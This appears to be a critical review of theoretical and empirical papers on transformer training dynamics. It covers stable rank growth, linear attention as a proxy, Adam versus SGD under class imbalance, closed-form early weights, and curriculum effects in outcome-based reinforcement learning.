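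The stable rank of the change rose gradually in all four settings and stayed low compared with that of the initial matrices. In the CIFAR-10 layer that the paper plots, it remained in single digits over 80,000 iterations. Training with SGD gave similar results.

The rise in stable rank alone is weak evidence for the theorem. The change in a matrix starts at zero, and ten equally large rank-one updates in orthogonal directions would give it a stable rank of ten without any saddle points. The low values need more explanation, but that explanation need not assume diagonal weights. Boix-Adserà and colleagues cite *InRank*, a concurrent paper that found the same growth in MLP layers and explained it with a theory of linear networks at the standard initial scale. The plots of stable rank also average over heads, which would blur increases of one in a single head's rank.

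Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by multiplying the starting weights of a six-layer vision transformer by different factors. Smaller starting weights led to lower-rank changes, consistent with the theorem. However, the experiment compared eigenvalues and ranks, which should grow in stages under both the theorem and the linear-attention regression model with separate rank-one weights. Measuring the plateaus would be a sharper test. Making the starting weights ten times smaller adds $2.3/|g|$ to the first plateau under the theorem, but it makes the plateaus ten times as long in the linear-attention model, because without the softmax the output vanishes along with the attention scores.

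### Linear attention as a substitute for the full transformer

In *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) start from published observations about full transformers and check whether a restricted model reproduces them, which reverses the usual direction of testing. (This is not the paper on preconditioned gradient descent, which shares some of the same authors.) Their model has three layers of linear attention, a merged key-query matrix and no MLP. It learns in-context regression with five-dimensional inputs.

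They compared five features of training:

- Adam reduces the loss faster than SGD.
- The gradient noise is heavy-tailed, with far more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would produce.
- SGD passes through regions where the curvature is more uneven than it is along Adam's path.
- The loss curves less along the steps that Adam takes.
- Curvature grows with the size of the gradient.

All five appeared in the linear model, though the fifth did so only to some extent. The fifth is also the least specific to transformers, since earlier work had found it in other networks. To measure uneven curvature, Ahn and colleagues divided the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives by the median one. The table shows the SGD value of this ratio divided by the Adam value, next to published values for a full transformer.

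| Model | Iteration 750 | Iteration 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| Full transformer, layer 15 | 1.65 | 2.01 |
| Full transformer, layer 17 | 1.91 | 1.43 |
| Full transformer, layer 22 | 3.54 | 2.28 |
| Linear model, 20 examples per prompt | 1.76 | 1.58 |
| Linear model, 5 examples per prompt | 3.14 | 5.98 |
| Linear model, 20 examples with heavy-tailed inputs | 9.57 | 6.53 |

All the ratios exceed one, so they agree in direction. Their sizes can't be compared more closely, because the 9.57 figure has a standard deviation of 13.3 and the full-transformer study approximated the eigenvalues by the diagonal entries of the matrix.

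Ahn and colleagues also trained models with separate key and query matrices instead of a merged one, and the loss curves looked largely similar. The curves were also largely similar for an eight-layer model with 20-dimensional inputs and for a model with an added MLP on a nonlinear task. None of these runs restored the softmax, which Ahn and colleagues expect to change the learned attention patterns. The similar loss curves therefore do not show that the heads would attend to the same things with softmax.

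#### The same gap without attention

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) shows that Adam's advantage over SGD is not specific to attention, which makes that advantage weaker evidence for the linear model. The paper traces much of the gap in language models to rare words, which together make up a large share of text. In its GPT-2 experiments on WikiText-103, SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam improved on all of them.

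A loss with one weight per class shows why. Let class $k$ have frequency $\pi_k$ and loss $\tfrac12w_k^2$. Gradient descent on the average loss gives

$$w_k(t)=(1-\eta\pi_k)^t\,w_k(0).$$

With frequencies of 0.5 and 0.0005 and $\eta=2$, the common class reaches its minimum in one step, while the rare one needs about 690 steps to halve its weight. A step size above 4 would make the common class diverge, so increasing $\eta$ helps little. Sign descent moves both weights at the same speed.

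Kunstner and colleagues then produced the gap without attention. They added about 10,000 rare classes with five images each to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, so that rare classes made up half of the data. When they trained a convolutional network, Adam made progress on that half, but full-batch gradient descent made almost none. A linear softmax classifier showed the same contrast. Vision transformers, which use attention, trained about equally well with SGD and Adam on ordinary ImageNet and showed the gap only when the classes were imbalanced, so attention alone does not produce it.

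The regression task of Ahn and colleagues has no classes, so class imbalance cannot explain the gap in their model. The same pattern must therefore have at least two causes, and a linear model that reproduces it may not share the cause that matters in language models. Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that imbalance is the only cause. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) lists several rival explanations and cites a finding that, with small batches, carefully tuned SGD can perform about as well as Adam, so whether the pattern appears also depends on the training set-up.

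The linear model is more useful for testing proposed causes. Ahn and colleagues changed the inputs from a light-tailed to a heavy-tailed distribution. The gradient noise became heavier-tailed, but Adam's relative advantage hardly changed. This counts against heavy-tailed noise as the main cause, at least in this model, and agrees with earlier experiments in which Adam's advantage persisted in full-batch training. Adding layers did increase the advantage.

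Later work has used the comparison to justify studying linear attention more generally. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites it when describing linear attention as a valuable proxy for transformer dynamics, and Goel and colleagues say more cautiously that theory about the optimisation of linear attention may generalise. Ahn and colleagues themselves warn that regression may not capture the relevant features of language data. Their results support using linear attention to study conditioning and optimisers, but do not test theorems about which weights form or in what order.

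### Closed-form weights compared with trained ones

A theory that predicts whole weight matrices is easier to prove wrong. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for every weight matrix of an attention-only transformer early in training. The model can have several layers, all trained together on natural text, and it keeps the softmax, the residual stream and positional information. Its restrictions are one-hot token vectors, one head per layer with a merged key-query matrix, no MLP, and initial weights at or near zero.

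After $s$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the formulas are

$$W_{\text{out}}\approx s\eta\,\bar B,\qquad V\approx\binom s2\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top,\qquad W_{KQ}\approx\left[3\binom s4+2\binom s3\right]\eta^4\,\bar Q,$$

where $V$ is the value matrix. The matrices on the right come from counting tokens in the training text:

- $\bar B$ records which token follows which. If "red" makes up 1% of the text and "ball" follows it 20% of the time, their entry is 0.002, minus a small centring term.
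- $\bar\Phi$ records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the context, so it links "fish" with "pond".
- $\bar Q$ combines the two. It gives an earlier token a high score if that token helps to predict what follows the current one.

The powers of $\eta$ reflect the order of learning. Each step adds about $\eta\bar B$ to the output matrix. The gradient of the value matrix contains the output matrix as a factor, so its successive steps are proportional to 0, 1, 2 and so on, which add up to $\binom s2$ after $s$ steps. The gradient of the attention scores contains both matrices, so it is smaller still. After five steps at $\eta=0.005$, the three coefficients are 0.025, 0.00025 and 0.00000002.

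#### The match on children's stories

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and sequences of 200 tokens. They used SGD with $\eta=0.005$ and compared the weights with the formulas over 100 epochs, about 3,200 steps. The lowest cosine similarities were 0.9995 for attention, 0.9992 for values and 0.9985 for the output matrix. At a cosine of 0.9985, 0.3% of the weights' squared norm lies outside the predicted direction. Two unrelated random matrices of this size would have a cosine of about 0.0003.

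This evidence goes far beyond the theorem, which for these settings covers only the first five steps. The theorem's bound for the key-query matrix is also too loose to be informative. It allows an error of $13s^5\eta^5T$, where $T$ is the sequence length, and it requires $\eta T\ge1$. Since $\bar Q$ has norm at most one, the predicted matrix has norm at most $s^4\eta^4/8$, so the allowed error is at least $104s$ times as large. Predicting zero would satisfy nearly the same bound. The claim about attention therefore depends on the experiment, which supports it well.

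At ten times the step size, training went further and the match weakened. All cosines were at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100, by which time the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. A cosine near 0.7 means about half of the matrix's squared norm is orthogonal to the formula's prediction. Cosines also do not depend on the size of a matrix, so they test the predicted directions but not the growth factors that multiply them.

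Im and colleagues then removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time in the model trained with the larger step size.

| Matrix without its predicted component | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.349 |
| Key-query matrix of one layer | 5.350 to 5.361 |
| Value matrix of one layer | 6.192 to 6.526 |
| Output matrix | 8.287 |

The output and value components matter a great deal. Without the output component, the model's loss is higher than 8.01, the loss from guessing uniformly among the 3,000 words. The attention component barely matters at this stage, although it points in the predicted direction. Im and colleagues expected this ranking from the orders in $\eta$. It means that the formulas are better at explaining how the model's attention starts to form than at explaining its predictions from context. A complementary test that keeps only the predicted components would show how much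 of the model's performance they account for together.

#### The match in Pythia

Pythia-1.4B is an open language model whose developers published checkpoints throughout training. It has MLPs and several heads per layer, so its matrices do not correspond one-to-one to those in the formulas. Im and colleagues passed each token through the model by itself, averaged the key-query products of each layer's heads and converted the result into scores between tokens. They then compared the covariance matrix of these scores with that of $\bar Q$, and did the same for the layer outputs and the predicted value matrix.

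Agreement was strong early in training, except for attention in the first layer. Agreement declined over the first 512 steps, starting in the earlier layers. Heads in a middle layer diverged from one another sooner than heads in an early or late layer. Word statistics from a second web corpus gave very similar results for the embeddings, so the match depends on features that English web texts share.

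This comparison is less specific than the one on TinyStories. Shuffling the token labels in the prediction would give a better baseline than zero, because the cosine between two covariance matrices is never negative and a few dominant directions can make it large. Averaging over heads also hides what individual heads do.

The TinyStories experiment is the most direct test of a mechanism among the natural-data tests discussed here, because the formulas for values and attention are specific to how these matrices train together. The output formula is less distinctive because its leading term is the first gradient step of any softmax classifier that starts at zero and predicts the next token from the current one, with or without attention.

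### Reinforcement learning on chains

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on rewards instead of correct outputs. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask why a model learns sensible intermediate steps when the reward depends only on the final answer. They examine one claim, starting with existence proofs and ending with language models.

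The prompt lists the edges of two separate directed chains with $n$ vertices each, in any order, followed by a starting vertex. The model writes one vertex at a time until it reaches the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if this is the chain it started on and 0 otherwise.

#### Efficient and inefficient solutions

Ran-Milo and colleagues first show that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can give the answer in one step with accuracy close to 1 for all chain lengths. However, a single-layer transformer can solve the task if it writes out intermediate steps. In their construction, the current vertex attends most strongly to the edge that leaves it, and the value matrix maps that edge to its destination. The model then follows the chain with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

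With other weights, the model earns almost the same reward very inefficiently. It usually steps backward, sometimes forward and almost never to the other chain, so it wanders until it happens to reach the right end. On a chain of ten vertices, a walk that goes backward three times out of four takes about 29,500 moves on average to get from the first vertex to the last, while the direct route takes 9. The reward does not favour the short route, so any preference for it must come from training.

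#### The assumptions

The training analysis assumes the following:

- The model is one layer of linear attention. It may output only vertices and may not repeat the previous one.
- At the start, a forward step is more probable than a backward step by a fixed margin, as if pretraining had taught the model a little about the task. Switching chains also has a probability above some constant.
- Training is gradient flow on the exact expected reward and changes only the attention matrix.
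- The attention matrix starts out treating all vertices alike.
- The value matrix is fixed, and each edge adds equally to the scores of its two endpoints.

Because of the symmetry, only three attention scores matter: $\alpha$ for the edge leaving the current vertex, $\beta$ for the edge entering it, and $\gamma$ for all other edges. In the middle of a chain, the next vertex has an output score of $\alpha+\gamma$, the previous one has $\beta+\gamma$, and most others have $2\gamma$. A forward step is therefore $e^{\alpha-\beta}$ times as probable as a backward step.

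#### Why short examples matter

The proof turns on long jumps, moves that change the distance to the end by two or more. After such a jump, the symmetry of the two chains makes either end equally likely. If $h$ is the probability of at least one long jump and $S$ the probability of success without one, the expected reward is

$$(1-h)\,S+\tfrac12h=\tfrac12+(1-h)\left(S-\tfrac12\right).$$

Suppose each move has a 5% chance of being a long jump. The chance of making no long jumps is 86% when starting three moves from the end, but 0.6% when starting 100 moves away. From the distant start, the reward is almost a coin toss whatever else the model does, so there is hardly any gradient.

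The positive theorem requires that a share $c$ of the training examples start within a constant distance of the end. After training for a time of order $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$, each step is a forward step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, even from starting points further away than any in training. The theorem also excludes examples of intermediate length, apparently only to make the proof work. Its guarantee applies to single steps, so with $\varepsilon=0.01$, 99 steps in a row could all be correct only 37% of the time.

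The negative theorem covers training sets in which every start is at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. On these sets, training leaves the model's outputs almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

#### Runs with the assumptions relaxed

Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained the attention and value matrices together from tiny Gaussian weights, using sampled rewards and Adam. This removes the symmetric start, the fixed values, the exact gradients and the built-in forward preference, but the model is still one layer of linear attention.

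With starting points spread evenly along the chain, the unrestricted model solved 100%, 100% and 99.3% of test examples for $n=4$, 8 and 12. It did so by following the chain directly in 100%, 99.3% and 94.2% of cases. When trained for $n=12$ only on starts at most four steps from the end, it followed the chain correctly on every test example, including those that needed up to 11 steps. For $n=5$, adding easier examples to the training set improved accuracy on the hardest ones.

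These runs help test the mechanism because they record the model's route as well as its answer. However, the chains are too short to test the predicted growth with $n^2$ or the exponential delay. The experiments with a single chain length also limited the output to $n+1$ tokens, which rules out very long walks. If this limit applied during training as well as testing, the reward itself favoured short routes, and the runs are weaker evidence that training would produce short routes without the limit.

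#### Tests on Qwen and Llama

For the tests on language models, Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced the chains with shuffled equations in 15 variables, each equal to 0 or 1. The model must find the value of one variable, and a problem's difficulty is the length of the longest chain of dependencies leading to that variable. They trained two open three-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for 800 steps with an RL method that compares several answers to the same problem and rewards a correct final answer in the required format. They then tested the models on 1,000 problems of the greatest difficulty, level 15.

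| Training problems | Qwen accuracy | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Training on hard problems alone left both models close to the 50% expected from guessing. A control experiment with Qwen rules out the number of difficulty levels as the explanation. It compared two training sets with the same number of levels and the same share of the hardest problems. Training on levels 5, 10 and 15 gave 96.8%, while training on levels 13, 14 and 15 gave 52.9%.

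A smaller Qwen-style model, pretrained on worked solutions of up to 10 operations, showed the same contrast on problems with 20 operations. It solved 43% after hard-only training and 85% after mixed training. These figures count a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts was right, so they are not comparable with the accuracies in the table.

The results agree with the theorems, but other explanations also fit them. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* also predicts that a range of difficulties helps when only the final answer earns a reward, because the model learns the easiest cases first and moves on to harder ones. It predicts long plateaus where the range has abrupt gaps, whereas the positive theorem of Ran-Milo and colleagues permits a gap. Comparing learning curves for training sets with and without gaps could help distinguish the two explanations. In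 *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues find another reason that easier examples matter. Their restricted model with $L$ layers can handle graphs of diameter up to $3^L$, or 27 for three layers, and it learns the general algorithm only if most training graphs are within that limit.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also looked at how Qwen reached its answers. On problems with a single chain of dependencies, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back from the target and then computing forward. Qwen may have learned this orderly method in pretraining, so attributing it to RL would require a comparison with Qwen's solutions before RL. The backward search also has no counterpart in the theory, where training suppresses backward steps.

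The positive theorem implies that training only on very short examples should be enough to solve long ones, as it was in the one-layer runs. The language models also needed some easy examples, but, contrary to this prediction, they still failed on the hardest problems after training on only very simple ones.
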